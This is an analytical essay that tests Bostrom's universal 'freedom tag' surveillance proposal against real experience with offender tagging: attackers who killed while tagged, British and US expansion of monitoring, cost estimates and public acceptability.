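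A missing freedom tag would be more noticeable in Bostrom's sketch than a bare ankle is today, because everybody else would be wearing a tag, and other people's cameras would record the person without one. Sensors in buildings would also help. All this might shrink the gap considerably, but it would not help officers tell a plotter from the millions of people whose tags had broken that week.

### Attackers who kept to their conditions

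In July 2016, Adel Kermiche and another young man killed Father Jacques Hamel, 85, during morning Mass in Saint-Étienne-du-Rouvray, Normandy. Kermiche was 19 and awaiting trial after two attempts to reach Syria. That March, a judge had released him to live with his parents and wear an electronic tag, despite the prosecutors' objections.

After the attack, François Molins, then the Paris prosecutor, said Kermiche's conditions had allowed him to leave the house between 8.30 a.m. and 12.30 p.m. on weekdays. He entered the church on a Tuesday at about half past nine. His tag was meant to show whether he was at home during his curfew, which did not apply at that hour. His accomplice, Abdel Malik Petitjean, had no tag. French security services had circulated a photograph of Petitjean four days before the attack, after a warning from abroad, but they did not know his name.

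A GPS tag would have shown Kermiche's route to the church, but it probably would not have saved Hamel. No exclusion zone covered the building, and a young man walking through his own town on a weekday morning is not suspicious.

The attack at Fishmongers' Hall in London is another test of the same point, with better tagging equipment. Usman Khan had spent eight years in prison for his part in a terrorist plot, and he wore a GPS tag after his release in December 2018. In November 2019 he travelled from Stafford to the hall for an event run by a prison education programme and stabbed to death Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones, who both worked with the programme.

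The officials managing Khan had approved the journey. His tag could have confirmed that he was where they expected him to be, but it could not show that he was carrying knives and wearing a fake suicide belt under his coat. In 2021 the inquest jury criticised how the agencies had managed Khan and shared information about him. It also criticised the security at the event, where a search at the door would have found the knives.

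Courts and probation officers set conditions that leave people free to work, see family and pursue rehabilitation. A patient attacker can use that freedom, and more reasonable conditions give him more of it. Officials can tighten conditions for a handful of people, but keeping everyone away from every church and conference hall would be a form of imprisonment.

### An attack after repeated violations

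The Chicago case differs because the monitoring system appears to have detected a problem. According to an indictment published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Lawrence Reed used petrol and a lighter to set a passenger on fire on a Blue Line train on 17 November 2025, intending to cause death and serious injury. AM 590 The Answer's *Federal judge orders man held on federal terrorism charge* (2025) reports that Reed was on court-ordered electronic monitoring in an unrelated battery case. CBS News' *Lawrence Reed, charged with setting woman on fire on CTA train* adds that the battery case involved an alleged attack on a social worker at a psychiatric hospital in August, and that police had previously arrested Reed more than 70 times.

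Piekos (2025), in *Man accused of setting woman on fire on CTA Blue Line train*, reports that prosecutors from the State's Attorney's office pushed for Reed's detention in August. Fox News' *Chicago train attack suspect repeatedly violated curfew movement restrictions records show* quotes a hearing transcript in which the judge told them that she could not "keep everybody in jail".

Reed left home without permission and returned late, according to Cook County's monitoring logs. WRGA News lists violations on 9 November, overnight on 12–13 and 14–15 November, and again on 15 November. Some set off "escalated alerts", which indicate prolonged or serious non-compliance. Further alerts occurred on the night of the attack, which took place at around 9 p.m.

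If the logs are right, the tag worked, and its earlier alerts gave the authorities about a week to take Reed back to court. That was the better opportunity, because by the evening of the 17th it was probably too late for an alert to help much. An officer would have had to find him on a moving train and would not have known what he was about to do.

Many people break curfew several times without attacking anyone, so those alerts look like a stronger warning in hindsight than they were at the time. But prosecutors already considered Reed dangerous, so his violations should have been more urgent than the same violations by someone like Mark.

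The case has moved slowly. In November 2025, a federal judge ordered Reed detained pending trial. In January 2026, his lawyers were seeking his mental health records, and he also faced charges over an alleged attack on two other train passengers in March 2025. He was then due in court in late August for a hearing on whether he was competent to stand trial, according to CBS News' *Lawrence Reed, man charged with setting woman on fire*.

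### People who absconded from terrorism-prevention orders

The Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measure (TPIM) is the closest Britain comes to surveillance of potential mass killers. Ministers can use it, with a court's permission, against people they believe are involved in terrorism but cannot prosecute or deport. The person usually has to wear a GPS tag and stay at a set address overnight. Other conditions can restrict travel, money, phones, computers and contact with named people. The Ministry of Justice counts people on TPIMs among the "specials".

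Ibrahim Magag absconded from a TPIM in December 2012 and Mohammed Ahmed Mohamed in November 2013, both within two years of the system's launch. Ministers had placed ten people under TPIMs by then, so one in five had absconded. Seven of the 52 people who had been under control orders, the stricter system that TPIMs replaced, had also absconded.

These rates look much worse than the Florida results, but the groups are tiny and unusual. Some of these men strongly wanted to leave the country and had contacts who might help them, and they were under restrictions without having been convicted of anything. Nobody reached Magag or Mohamed in time to stop them leaving, whatever their tags registered.

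When someone on a TPIM goes missing, surveillance has failed, but the measure has not necessarily failed to prevent an attack. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, told MPs that the police and the Security Service did not regard either man as a direct threat to the public in Britain at the time. If that was correct, the measures may have mattered more for stopping travel to fight abroad, which they had probably failed to do.

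Parliament responded in 2015 by restoring a power that ministers had given up along with control orders, to make a person live away from their home area. This changed the person's circumstances and did not depend on a better tag. Someone who lives far from his friends has fewer people to hide him, and strangers may notice sooner that he has gone. But relocation is a heavy burden on him and his family, and it can't be applied to everyone, because most of a population can't be moved to places where they know nobody.

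### Are the failures a fair sample?

People who judge tagging by these cases will tend to underrate it, because newspapers report killings by tagged people but have no way of reporting when a tag kept someone at home. For every attacker like Khan, there may be several people who dropped a plan because they knew officials were following their movements.

The official reviews of TPIMs partly support this reply. David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws when Magag and Mohamed absconded, could read the secret intelligence on each case. He concluded that the measures gave the public real protection against people the state could not put on trial. He also saw the two disappearances as a sign of a serious weakness and recommended bringing relocation back.

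Anderson's view deserves weight because he was better placed than any outside critic. But he was assessing the whole package, so his conclusion is little evidence about the tag itself. A ban on contacting certain people might break up a plot even if the suspect wore no tag, and the police and Security Service may watch the same person in other ways. Reviewers also can't know what a suspect would have done without the restrictions, and some suspects would never have attacked anyone.

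Even a perfect record would be limited evidence of safety. Suppose officials monitored 100 very dangerous people for ten years, or 1,000 person-years, and none of them attacked anyone. The officials could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 attacks per 1,000 people a year. Even one attack could be too many, but a rate that high among the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would mean 24 attacks a year.

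The record therefore can't show that tags fail with determined people in general. But some determined people have killed while wearing one, so tagging of this kind can't be relied on where a defence has to work nearly every time.

### Would richer sensing have made a difference?

With someone who isn't afraid of punishment, a tag can help only if it leads somebody to intervene. Often it does this indirectly, by revealing a breach for which the authorities may be able to detain a dangerous man before he does anything worse. Breaking a TPIM is a crime, and other breaches can also lead to custody. The authorities seem to have missed this chance with Reed. They had no such chance with Kermiche on the morning he killed Hamel or with Khan on his trip to London, because neither man was breaking his location conditions.

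A freedom tag would have had a much better chance of stopping Khan. He carried the knives and the fake belt for hours while he travelled to the event and attended it before he attacked. A camera running while he dressed would very likely have shown them, and the police would have had time to meet his train. Kermiche would have been harder to stop because he lived close to the church, but a camera might have shown his knife before he arrived. In Reed's case, footage of him carrying petrol towards a train station would at least have been a more specific warning than a missed curfew.

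This counts in Bostrom's favour, because the tags recorded only where these attackers were, which was far less revealing than what they carried.

But somebody would still have had to act on richer information, and the authorities already had some information about Khan and Kermiche. According to evidence at Khan's inquest, the Security Service had received intelligence before his release that he might carry out an attack, but the people managing him day to day did not know this. In France, the news site Mediapart reported in 2018 that a police intelligence officer had noticed Kermiche's Telegram messages a few days before the murder, but the warning did not reach anyone who could use it in time. A camera feed would have added to the evidence, but it would not have got these warnings to the people who needed them.

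In another British case, the police watched a man as closely as they reasonably could and still did not prevent an attack. Sudesh Amman left prison in January 2020 after serving a sentence for terrorism offences, and the police were worried enough to have armed undercover officers follow him on foot. On 2 February he took a knife from a shop in Streatham, south London, and stabbed two people in the street before the officers shot him dead. The attack lasted about a minute, and both victims survived.

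The officers' presence very probably saved lives. But the inquest jury found that the probation service had missed an opportunity to recall Amman to prison two days earlier, when he bought items that police suspected were for a fake suicide belt. Surveillance had detected the purchase, but the probation service misjudged what it meant.

It took a team of armed officers to watch one man, Amman, closely enough to respond within a minute. That speed was adequate against a knife attack, because the attacker could hurt only people near him. Stopping someone a minute after he had released a contagious pathogen would achieve very little, so officers would have to act while he was still preparing.

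Preparing a pathogen might take months, so a camera would have much more time to record the preparations than it would have had with Amman or Kermiche. But a microbiologist's work has many more innocent explanations than a knife hidden under a coat on the way to a conference. An officer would therefore be making the same kind of judgment that went wrong with Amman, with less evidence.

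## How far has tagging spread beyond its first purpose?

A government can respond to failures like these by tagging more people or watching them more closely. Britain and the United States have done both, though full prisons and immigration policy, rather than terrorism, have driven most of the growth. England and Wales started national tagging in 1999 with curfews for offenders. Officials there now also use tags to detect drinking, track people facing deportation, and check whether a convicted burglar was near a new burglary.

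Tagging's expansion beyond its first purpose is an example of mission creep, in which a monitoring system spreads to new people, purposes, data or periods. In England and Wales this happened mostly in the open, despite the word "creep". In September 2021 the government publicly committed to raising the number of people on tags from about 13,500 to 25,000 by 2025, and it met the target. The National Audit Office counts 13,400 people in January 2021 and 28,700 in March 2026. Officials changed the definition in 2025, so the comparison is rough.

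### New groups and new purposes

The table shows when the main groups became eligible. The dates from 2018 onwards come from the National Audit Office, except the last, which is when the scheme actually began.

| Date | Who could get a tag | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Prisoners leaving early on a home curfew, and people serving a curfew as a sentence | Free prison places, punish |
| 2008 | Adults on bail, if the court would otherwise have refused bail | Avoid custody before trial |
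| November 2018 | People under GPS conditions, nationally | Check movements and exclusion zones |
| March 2021 | People on community sentences for alcohol-related crime | Enforce a drinking ban |
| April 2021 | People leaving prison after certain thefts, burglaries and robberies | Deter and investigate crime |
| August 2021 | Immigration cases in England, under new legislation | Keep track of people on immigration bail |
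| November 2021 (Wales), June 2022 (England) | Prison leavers whose crimes involved alcohol | Limit or ban drinking |
| August 2023 | Prison leavers who might commit domestic abuse, in some areas | Protect victims |
| July 2025 | People under domestic abuse protection orders, including alleged abusers | Protect victims |
| March 2026 | More people on bail, after Parliament removed the 2008 restriction | Use tags more flexibly |
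| October 2026 | Many prisoners leaving early under the Sentencing Act 2026 | Free prison places |

The 1999 schemes covered convicted offenders. By March 2026, almost half of tagged people were on court or immigration bail, and a court could tag an alleged abuser who had never stood trial.

Local pilots have spread in a similar way. From 2017 to 2019, London tried GPS tags on people serving community sentences. A second pilot tagged people leaving prison after knife crimes, first in four boroughs and later in 2019 across the capital (Greater London Authority, 2024). By November 2022 it had put 971 tags on 881 people.

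The Sentencing Act 2026 is probably the largest single expansion of tagging so far. Many prisoners now leave after a third of their sentence and wear a tag until the 40% point, so someone serving three years would wear one for about ten weeks. People convicted of more serious sexual or violent offences leave halfway through and wear a tag until the 67% point, which is about 18 months for a nine-year sentence. Officials exempt anyone who would wear the tag for less than 30 days, so most people released after a third of a sentence shorter than about 15 months aren't tagged.

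About 700 prisoners left prison on the first day, 1 October, and some 4,500 are due out early by June 2027, according to Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026). The ministry forecasts that up to 22,000 more people will be tagged each year from 2027, including around 13,000 leaving prison, 8,000 on bail and 1,000 on community orders. Many will wear a tag only briefly, so the number tagged on any given day will rise by less than 22,000.

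### New uses of the data: matching tags to crime scenes

The theft and burglary scheme uses location data to check whether tagged people were near a reported crime, which a curfew tag never allowed. Police send details of a reported burglary, robbery or theft to a unit at the Ministry of Justice, where software searches for anyone on the scheme whose tag recorded two consecutive positions within 100 metres of the crime. The time window can be up to 12 hours, plus ten minutes. Staff check each match before sending the police a "proximity alert".

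Sinclair and McAlonan report that police submitted about 1.2 million crimes to the scheme between April 2021 and December 2024 and received 31,963 alerts. (The evaluation describes this as under 1% of searches, but its own totals give 2.7%.) The alerts led to 237 charges or summonses and 163 convictions, less than 1% of all convictions for these crimes in the participating areas. These figures may overstate the scheme's effect, because some police forces credited it with prosecutions of people who weren't on it, and the rest might have been convicted on other evidence anyway.

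The larger benefit may have gone to people who didn't commit the crime. The 16,000 avoided arrests mentioned earlier are Sinclair and McAlonan's estimate for three years in which police would otherwise have made about 106,000. They compared the change in arrests in participating areas with the change elsewhere. The starting year fell in the pandemic, and arrests in the two sets of areas had been following slightly different trends before the scheme began.

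The estimate also looks high because it implies that the scheme prevented nearly five arrests for each of the group's roughly 3,360 completed tagging orders. The typical person was on the scheme for about six months. Officers told evaluators that the data helped them dismiss suspects, so the benefit is probably real, but it may be much smaller than 16,000 prevented arrests.

The scheme grew before anyone had measured its effects. According to Police Professional's *Burglars, thieves and robbers to be tagged on release to cut reoffending*, it began in six police areas, where officials expected to tag 250 people in the first six months. They added 13 more areas that September, as planned, and in October 2022 lowered the minimum sentence for inclusion from 12 months to 90 days. The impact evaluation came out in August 2025. The remaining police forces are due to get a matching tool from September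 2027.

Police investigating other crimes can also ask for the past movements of a named person on the scheme. They made 607 such requests in 2023 and 2024, and officials accepted 462 of them. The most common recorded reason for refusal was that no location data existed for the period, followed by the request being too broad or technically invalid. Officials' checks stopped some requests, but a probationer's location record is now available for purposes well beyond checking that he complies with his own conditions.

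### Longer and closer monitoring

The maximum time a prisoner can spend on a home curfew before his normal release date has risen from 60 days in 1999 to 365 days now. This often benefits the prisoner, who spends the extra days on a tag instead of in a cell. Monitoring has also become more intrusive, because GPS tags are now more common than curfew tags.

Several American states have gone much further and required some sex offenders to wear GPS devices for life, in some cases after they have finished their sentences, when the device can no longer substitute for time in prison.

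### Immigration and pretrial tagging in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has monitored people since 2004 under a programme called Alternatives to Detention. Some wear ankle monitors, while others report by telephone or through SmartLINK, a phone app that uses facial recognition and GPS. Documented (2025) puts the number of people monitored at 182,617 in August 2025. That is a small share of ICE's caseload, which included about 7.6 million people outside detention in October 2024.

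The total has changed little recently, but the monitoring has become more intrusive. On 9 June 2025 ICE ordered staff to put ankle monitors on people in the programme "whenever possible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*, 2025). That September, 29,089 people were wearing them (Sanchez, *ICE increasing use of ankle monitors for non-detained migrants, new data shows*, 2025). By 11 July 2026 the number was 53,192, up from 20,012 at the first count of the second Trump administration (Kocher, *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors*, 2026).

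ICE did this through an internal memo, without a new law. Kocher describes hundreds of Haitians in Ohio, whom the government had allowed to stay under Temporary Protected Status, receiving letters in late July 2026 that told them to report to an office in Cincinnati. Many left wearing an ankle monitor. Morrissey (2025) reports in *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up* that people in the programme had been monitored for more than 700 days on average.

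The contractor, the GEO Group, has a financial interest in the more intrusive device. Scripps News reports that George Zoley, who runs the company, told investors in August 2026 that the app was "far less expensive than the ankle monitors" and predicted more monitors and more revenue. His remarks don't show that GEO influenced the policy.

American courts also tag people awaiting trial, as one did with Lawrence Reed in Chicago. Moves away from cash bail can increase this kind of tagging. A tag gives more freedom to defendants who would have waited in jail because they could not afford bail, but less to those who would have paid and gone home without a device. Illinois, which abolished cash bail in 2023, tries to protect the second group by allowing a tag only when no less restrictive condition would work and by making judges review the decision every 60 days.

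### Does tagging replace prison or add to it?

Net-widening means using a measure meant to replace prison on people who would not have gone to prison. The clearest evidence that tagging has replaced prison comes from schemes that select people already sentenced to prison, such as the Swedish, French and Australian schemes described earlier. Sweden's reform cut imprisonment in the eligible group by about 30 percentage points.

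Tagging also seems to replace prison time for those released early under the Sentencing Act. A prisoner who would have left at the 40% point now leaves at 33% and wears a tag for exactly the period he would otherwise have spent in prison. But in March 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a presumption in favour of tagging all prison leavers, with exceptions for unsuitable cases and short periods. For people who would have been out of prison by then anyway, the tag is an extra restriction.

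The theft and domestic abuse schemes add tags in the same way, because the people on them would have left prison anyway. Officials therefore can't justify these tags as a kinder alternative to prison. Adding tags isn't necessarily a fault, though, since the theft scheme seems to have reduced reoffending.

Bail is the hardest case to judge, because nobody can observe what a court would have done without the tag. Until March 2026, the law in England and Wales required courts to consider that question, but Parliament has removed the requirement. The ministry expects about 8,000 more tagged bail cases a year, partly because of the wider powers and partly because of the growing court backlog. Some of those people would probably have been on bail without a tag. If they break the new conditions, they could end up in custody, which tagging was supposed to help people avoid.

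In American immigration enforcement, monitoring seems to have added to detention more than it has replaced it. In autumn 2024 ICE was detaining about 37,000 people and monitoring 179,000, a total of 216,000. By early 2026 the total was about 248,280, according to TRAC, a research centre that analyses government data. Detention might have grown faster without the monitors. But during Biden's presidency, The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring* found that ICE was less and less willing to release people with a court date and no monitoring.

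These studies can't show what share of all tags replace prison, because researchers who want to compare tagging with prison pick schemes where prison was the alternative.

### When tagging shrank

ICE's programme is also the best example of a large reduction. It had about 30,000 people on ankle monitors when Biden took office and 4,874 by March 2023, according to figures republished by LexisNexis. At first ICE mostly switched people to the phone app. Then the whole programme shrank, from 377,980 people in December 2022 to 281,613 three months later and about 180,000 by late 2024. Monitoring on this scale can evidently be cut back quickly. But ICE kept the contract and its freedom to choose the device, and TRAC's *ICE Increases Use of GPS Monitoring for Immigrants in Alternatives to Detention* (2024) describes ankle monitor use rising again by March 2024, while Biden was still in office.

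Courts have imposed more durable limits. In 2019 the supreme courts of Georgia and North Carolina ruled on privacy grounds against lifetime GPS monitoring for some sex offenders who had completed their sentences. North Carolina's legislature later replaced lifetime orders with a ten-year limit. But a federal appeals court had upheld Wisconsin's lifetime scheme in 2016, so the outcome depends on the state and the group being monitored. A class action filed in June 2026, *M.O. v. Helland*, challenges the ICE memo. When it was filed, the policy was about a year old and tens of thousands of people were wearing the devices.

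A lack of money can stop tagging even when the law allows it. California's voters approved lifetime GPS monitoring for many sex offenders in 2006, but the measure didn't settle who would monitor people after parole or who would pay for it, and the authorities have largely left post-parole monitoring unenforced. Ireland authorised tagging in 2006 but barely used it for two decades. It is only now starting a pilot of 30 to 50 tags, according to The Irish Times' *Ankle monitors could be placed on some offenders next week* (2026).

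Regulators and expiry dates have a weaker record. Britain's Information Commissioner found in 2024 that the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks of a GPS pilot covering up to 600 migrants, but the pilot had already ended. The law behind TPIMs, the terrorism-prevention orders, lapses every five years unless ministers and Parliament renew it. They have to reconsider the power each time, but they can easily keep it, as they did in 2016 and 2021.

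### Would a universal system spread too?

A surveillance system built to prevent catastrophes would almost certainly end up being used for ordinary policing, which Bostrom counts as a benefit. Crime-scene matching shows why officials would find this use hard to resist. Once they have a record of where people have been, refusing to check it after a burglary seems unreasonable, particularly when it might clear an innocent suspect. Video from a freedom tag would be far more useful to detectives than a location accurate to within 100 metres.

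Opponents worry that surveillance will be extended to new purposes. Bostrom's case for surveillance covers only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but a later government could use the same cameras to find illegal immigrants, strikers or people seeking a banned medical treatment. The ICE memo is an example of officials rapidly changing how they use an existing monitoring programme. It is stronger evidence for this worry than the growth of tagging in England and Wales, where most of the expansion came through new laws or published schemes.

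Defenders of surveillance can reply that after 27 years of national tagging, only about one person in 2,000 in England and Wales wears a tag. Authorities have limited tagging to people with some link to crime or immigration enforcement, and voters have never come close to accepting it for themselves. Voters might resist new uses of a universal system more fiercely than new uses of ankle tags, because they would be wearing the device too.

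That is a fair point about what the public would accept, but the checks that have limited tagging would be weaker against a universal system. A court that ends lifetime GPS monitoring for a group of sex offenders takes a limited risk. Judges would be much more reluctant to shut down a system that the government credited with preventing mass killing, especially if the evidence was secret. Lawmakers could still restrict the data to a short list of crimes and require a record of each search. Cryptography could help enforce those limits, but the same lawmakers or their successors could lengthen the list.

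Budgets would also do less to limit the expansion of a universal system once it was running. An agency that wants to tag another thousand people has to buy the devices and pay somebody to fit them. If everyone already wore a freedom tag, monitoring for a new crime might require little more than a software change and staff to handle the extra alerts.

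## What would it cost to monitor everyone?

Monitoring everyone would cost about 40% of the world's economic output at the price of an ankle tag, and less than 1% at the price Bostrom mentions. Neither figure is a good estimate for a freedom tag, whose cost would depend heavily on how often somebody had to visit the wearer in person.

### Two very different prices

Bostrom points out that a system of freedom tags could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, but he doesn't work out what a tag would cost. The prison and probation service estimates that monitoring one person with an ankle tag in England and Wales costs an average of £4,900 a year, according to the National Audit Office. The total for 2025-26 was about £133 million, which includes probation's costs but not those of the police and courts.

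The pound was worth just over $1.30 on 2 December 2026, according to Currency News UK's *Pound Sterling to Dollar Forecast* (2026). At that rate, £4,900 is about $6,370, or 45 times Bostrom's figure. The last row of the table uses the IMF's projection that world output will be $126.3 trillion in 2026 (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

| | Bostrom's figure | Ankle tags in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
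| Cost per person per year | $140 (£108) | £4,900 ($6,370) |
| Cost for 8 billion people | $1.1 trillion (£0.9 trillion) | £39 trillion ($51 trillion) |
| Share of world output | 0.9% | 40% |

Bostrom's estimate of "less than 1 per cent" of world output was only roughly right when he published it in 2019. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive at $140 each would have cost 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, or 0.8% after adjusting for price differences between countries. World output in dollars has since grown by more than 40%, partly through inflation.

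The burden would also be uneven. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, $140 is 14% of output. Bostrom's system has to cover such countries, so richer ones would probably have to pay for their monitoring.

### What the £4,900 pays for

Nobody has published a full breakdown, but the contracts are enough for a rough one. Serco's contract is worth £330 million and Allied's is worth £175 million, including possible extensions to 2032. The table assumes that this spending is spread evenly over eight years and that about 27,000 people are on tags.

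| Part of the service | Cost per year | Cost per tagged person |
|---|---|---|
| Serco: home visits and monitoring staff | £41 million | £1,500 |
| Allied: tags and the monitoring system | £22 million | £800 |
| 183 specialist probation posts | up to £8 million | up to £300 |
| Everything else in the official total | £62 million | £2,300 |

The last row is the largest and least clear. It presumably includes ordinary probation officers' time and the government's own staff and computer systems.

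Equipment is a fairly small part of the cost. Even if Allied supplied everything free, tagging would still cost about £4,100 per person. Similarly, in the government's plans for the Sentencing Act, buying tags accounts for £21 million of the £105 million for extra tagging.

Serco's costs can't be split between visits and monitoring staff. But Serco planned from the start to save money by sending one officer instead of two on more of its visits, which would almost halve its field workforce. Visits must therefore be a substantial expense.

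Police costs would be on top of this. Police chiefs estimated in 2025 that the changes to tagging would cost their forces about £20 million more a year. If all of that were spent on the 8,000 extra bail cases the ministry expects each year, it would come to £2,500 per case.

### Why a freedom tag could cost less, or more

Small schemes cost a lot per person because their setup costs are divided among few people. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring: a progress update* (2022) reports that the GPS scheme for thieves and burglars cost £15.5 million in its first year and had 656 people on tags at the end of it, which is almost £24,000 each. In a system with billions of users, the development cost per person could be negligible, and mass production would make the devices cheaper.

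A universal system would also avoid much of Serco's routine work. Serco receives about 1,300 tasks a day from government agencies, and only about 220 of them are new orders. Freedom tags would need no court orders with start and end dates, and people could hang them round their own necks, so officers would have to visit only those who didn't. But if 1% of people refused, officers would still have to make 80 million visits.

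Using AI to review alerts would also save money, though experience with tagging suggests that better software doesn't always save much. Officials expected one new computer system, together with a new pricing model, to save 55 pence per tagged person per day. That is about £200 a year, or 4% of today's average cost.

Continuous video and audio would need far more data and computing than an ankle tag's signals. A budget of $140 per person per year is 1.6 cents an hour, which has to cover the device, the data connection, storage, AI analysis and staff. A simple program on the device could cut costs by discarding uneventful footage, but it might also discard the few seconds that mattered.

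Bostrom doesn't say whether the $140 would also cover the building sensors, inspectors and drones in his sketch.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose freedom tags produced alerts as often as ankle tags do, which is 18 to 105 times per wearer a year on the estimates given earlier. Suppose also that a reviewer spends one minute on each alert and works 1,700 hours a year.

- At the low end, 8 billion people produce 144 billion alerts. Reviewing them takes 2.4 billion hours, or about 1.4 million full-time reviewers.
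- At the high end, they produce 840 billion alerts. Reviewing them takes 14 billion hours, or about 8.2 million full-time reviewers.

Even the higher figure is about one reviewer for every thousand people monitored. If each reviewer cost $20,000 a year, that would come to between $3.50 and $21 per person monitored, which fits within Bostrom's $140. A minute may be too short to judge a video of somebody in a laboratory, and spending five minutes on each alert would multiply these numbers by five. But AI could dismiss most alerts before anyone saw them, so reviewing isn't obviously an obstacle.

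Bostrom's suggestion of showing each clip to 100 random citizens would be much more demanding. With the same number of alerts and a minute per viewing, everyone on Earth would have to watch clips of other people for 30 to 175 hours a year. The scheme could work only if the AI sent out very few clips.

Visits are more likely to be the problem. The next table assumes that each visit takes one officer two hours, including travel.

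| Share of alerts that need a visit | Officers needed, low estimate | Officers needed, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 170,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 million | 9.9 million |
| 1 in 10 | 17 million | 99 million |

If one alert in a hundred needs a visit, the visits take more staff than reviewing every alert. On the lowest estimate, Serco sends officials a breach pack for one alert in ten. If one in ten freedom tag alerts needed a visit, the high estimate is that monitoring would take 99 million officers. Even at $20,000 each, they would cost about $250 per person monitored, which is already well over Bostrom's figure.

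These numbers assume that officers are always busy, but some must be waiting nearby if they are to reach an alarm within minutes. Keeping one officer on duty day and night takes about five people, so a two-person unit takes about ten. One unit for every 10,000 people would require about 8 million officers worldwide, though existing police could do some of this work. In a city, 10,000 people might live within a few streets, but in the countryside they might be spread over several hours' drive, so a fast response there would need many more units.

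Tagging only "individuals of heightened concern", an alternative Bostrom describes, would cost far less. If one person in a thousand wore a tag, the total would be about $51 billion a year even at the full British price, or 0.04% of world output.

### Savings on prison

Governments like tagging partly because prison is expensive. Suppose a prison place costs £50,000 a year, a round number for illustration. Tagging 100 people costs £490,000, so the government breaks even if about ten of them would otherwise have been in prison. If 15 would have been, it saves £750,000 in prison costs, but if only five would have been, it saves £250,000, which is less than it spent on the tags.

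Officials assumed 15% in their 2017 business case, but the 2022 audit found that they had kept no records to support it. They also had too few cases to form reliable comparison groups. They estimated that the later expansion of tagging would break even if it kept about 5,000 offenders out of prison, or prevented about 9,000 repeat offences, by 2025-26. Sinclair and McAlonan estimated that the theft and burglary scheme prevented about 1,200 offences. Other schemes will have prevented some too, and many crimes never lead to a conviction, so the lower figure doesn't show that the expansion lost money.

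The savings may also take a long time to appear. When prisons are full, someone else soon takes the cell that a monitored offender would have occupied. The government gains a place it badly needs, but its prison bill falls only if it can close a prison or avoid building one.

Under universal surveillance, almost nobody wearing a tag would otherwise be in prison, because only about one person in 700 is in prison in England and Wales. Monitoring 700 people at the ankle tag price would cost £3.4 million and save at most one £50,000 prison place. Monitoring them at Bostrom's price would cost about £75,000, so emptying every prison would cover two-thirds of the bill.

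That makes his claim that the system would plausibly save money more reasonable than it first sounds. He also counts savings on police and courts, and expects economic benefits from greater trust. But he assumes that the system works and nearly eliminates many kinds of crime. Before crime fell, cameras would reveal many offences that now go unnoticed, and prosecuting even some of them could increase the number of prisoners. The savings would also be smaller in countries that imprison few people or spend little on each prisoner.

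### Overspending and abandoned software

Governments have found it hard to build the systems behind tagging, even for a few thousand people. The prison and probation service began a programme to modernise tagging in 2011, and bidding paused in 2013 after officials found that contractors had been overbilling. The programme came to depend on Gemini, a case management system that would have let police and probation officers look up offenders' movements for themselves.

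Capita was building Gemini, G4S supplied the tags, Airbus the mapping and Telefonica the mobile network. From 2016 the prison and probation service was responsible for making the parts work together. The planned launch slipped by 29 months, from September 2018 to February 2021, and Gemini still wasn't ready. Officials suspended the work that May and cancelled the contract in December.

This wasted £98 million, or about £6,400 for each of the 15,282 people on tags in March 2022. About £37 million had gone to Capita, £21 million to Airbus and £40 million to running the programme. The auditors blamed Capita for failing to fix defects and the service for coordinating the suppliers badly, while Capita mainly blamed the service. The auditors thought cancelling was the right decision by then, because carrying on until 2024 could have cost another £35 million with no certainty of a working system.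 The service then expected to spend £9.8 million on keeping its old software safe to use.

The next programme, which ran from 2021 to 2026, went better, but it overspent its £858 million budget by £42 million, or 5%. The move to new suppliers took longer than planned, so officials had to extend the old contracts and pay Serco's transition costs, plus a margin, for longer. The ministry has also agreed to pay Serco up to £48 million extra over the life of its contract, partly to cover delays outside the company's control.

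A 5% overrun on a worldwide system at Bostrom's price would be about $56 billion a year, which the world could afford. A failure like Gemini would be more serious. The prison and probation service could fall back on its old software when Gemini failed, but a government building its first universal system would have no older one to use. If it started building only after a black-ball technology had appeared, a 29-month delay could be disastrous.

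## What makes tagging acceptable, and would that carry over to everyone?

Even an affordable universal system would need people to accept it. Nearly everyone wearing a freedom tag would be innocent and free, so the only justification for tagging them would be that it might prevent a catastrophe, and judges have usually wanted more justification than an important purpose.

### What justifies Mark's tag

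Mark's tag is fairly easy to defend, for reasons that mostly disappear when everyone has to wear one.

| | Mark's tag | A freedom tag |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or charge | A court convicted him of theft | Almost all wearers have done nothing |
| Individual decision | A court made the order for him | One law covers everybody |
| Time limit | His order expires | Lifelong, unless lawmakers end the system |
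| Review | Officials can reconsider his conditions | Officials could review the system, but nobody could ask to leave it |
| Alternative | Possibly prison | Living without a tag |

Real schemes don't always meet all these conditions. For example, ministers can tag a terrorism suspect whom no court has convicted, but they need a court's permission. Designers of a universal system could also add safeguards, such as a law that expires unless Parliament renews it, but they would find it harder to replace the individual review. HM Inspectorate of Probation prompts staff to ask whether a tag is achieving its purpose and is still necessary and proportionate for the person wearing it. If the purpose is to find unknown plotters, no innocent person can show that their own tag has become unnecessary.

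The comparison with prison carries over more closely to tagging everyone. Just as an offender's tag seems lenient compared with prison, a freedom tag seems lenient compared with the destruction of civilisation. But a judge who tags Mark knows that prison is a real alternative, whereas nobody knows whether the catastrophe would ever happen.

### What wearers say

Some wearers are glad of the restriction. In the *Electronic monitoring briefing* from Nacro, a charity that works with people who have been in prison, one person describes asking to stay on the tag and going back to crime the day after it came off. But Nacro (2025) also told a House of Lords committee that many people feel stigma and shame about wearing a tag, and called for systems to reduce technical failures and the fear of them.

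Firmer numbers come from Florida, where Bales and colleagues interviewed 105 wearers for their 2010 study. Of these, 22% said they had lost a job because of the tag, though some might have lost it anyway once their employer learned of the conviction. About 43% thought the tag had harmed their relationship with a partner. The Swedish rise in employment was relative to prison, but for most people the alternative to a freedom tag is no tag.

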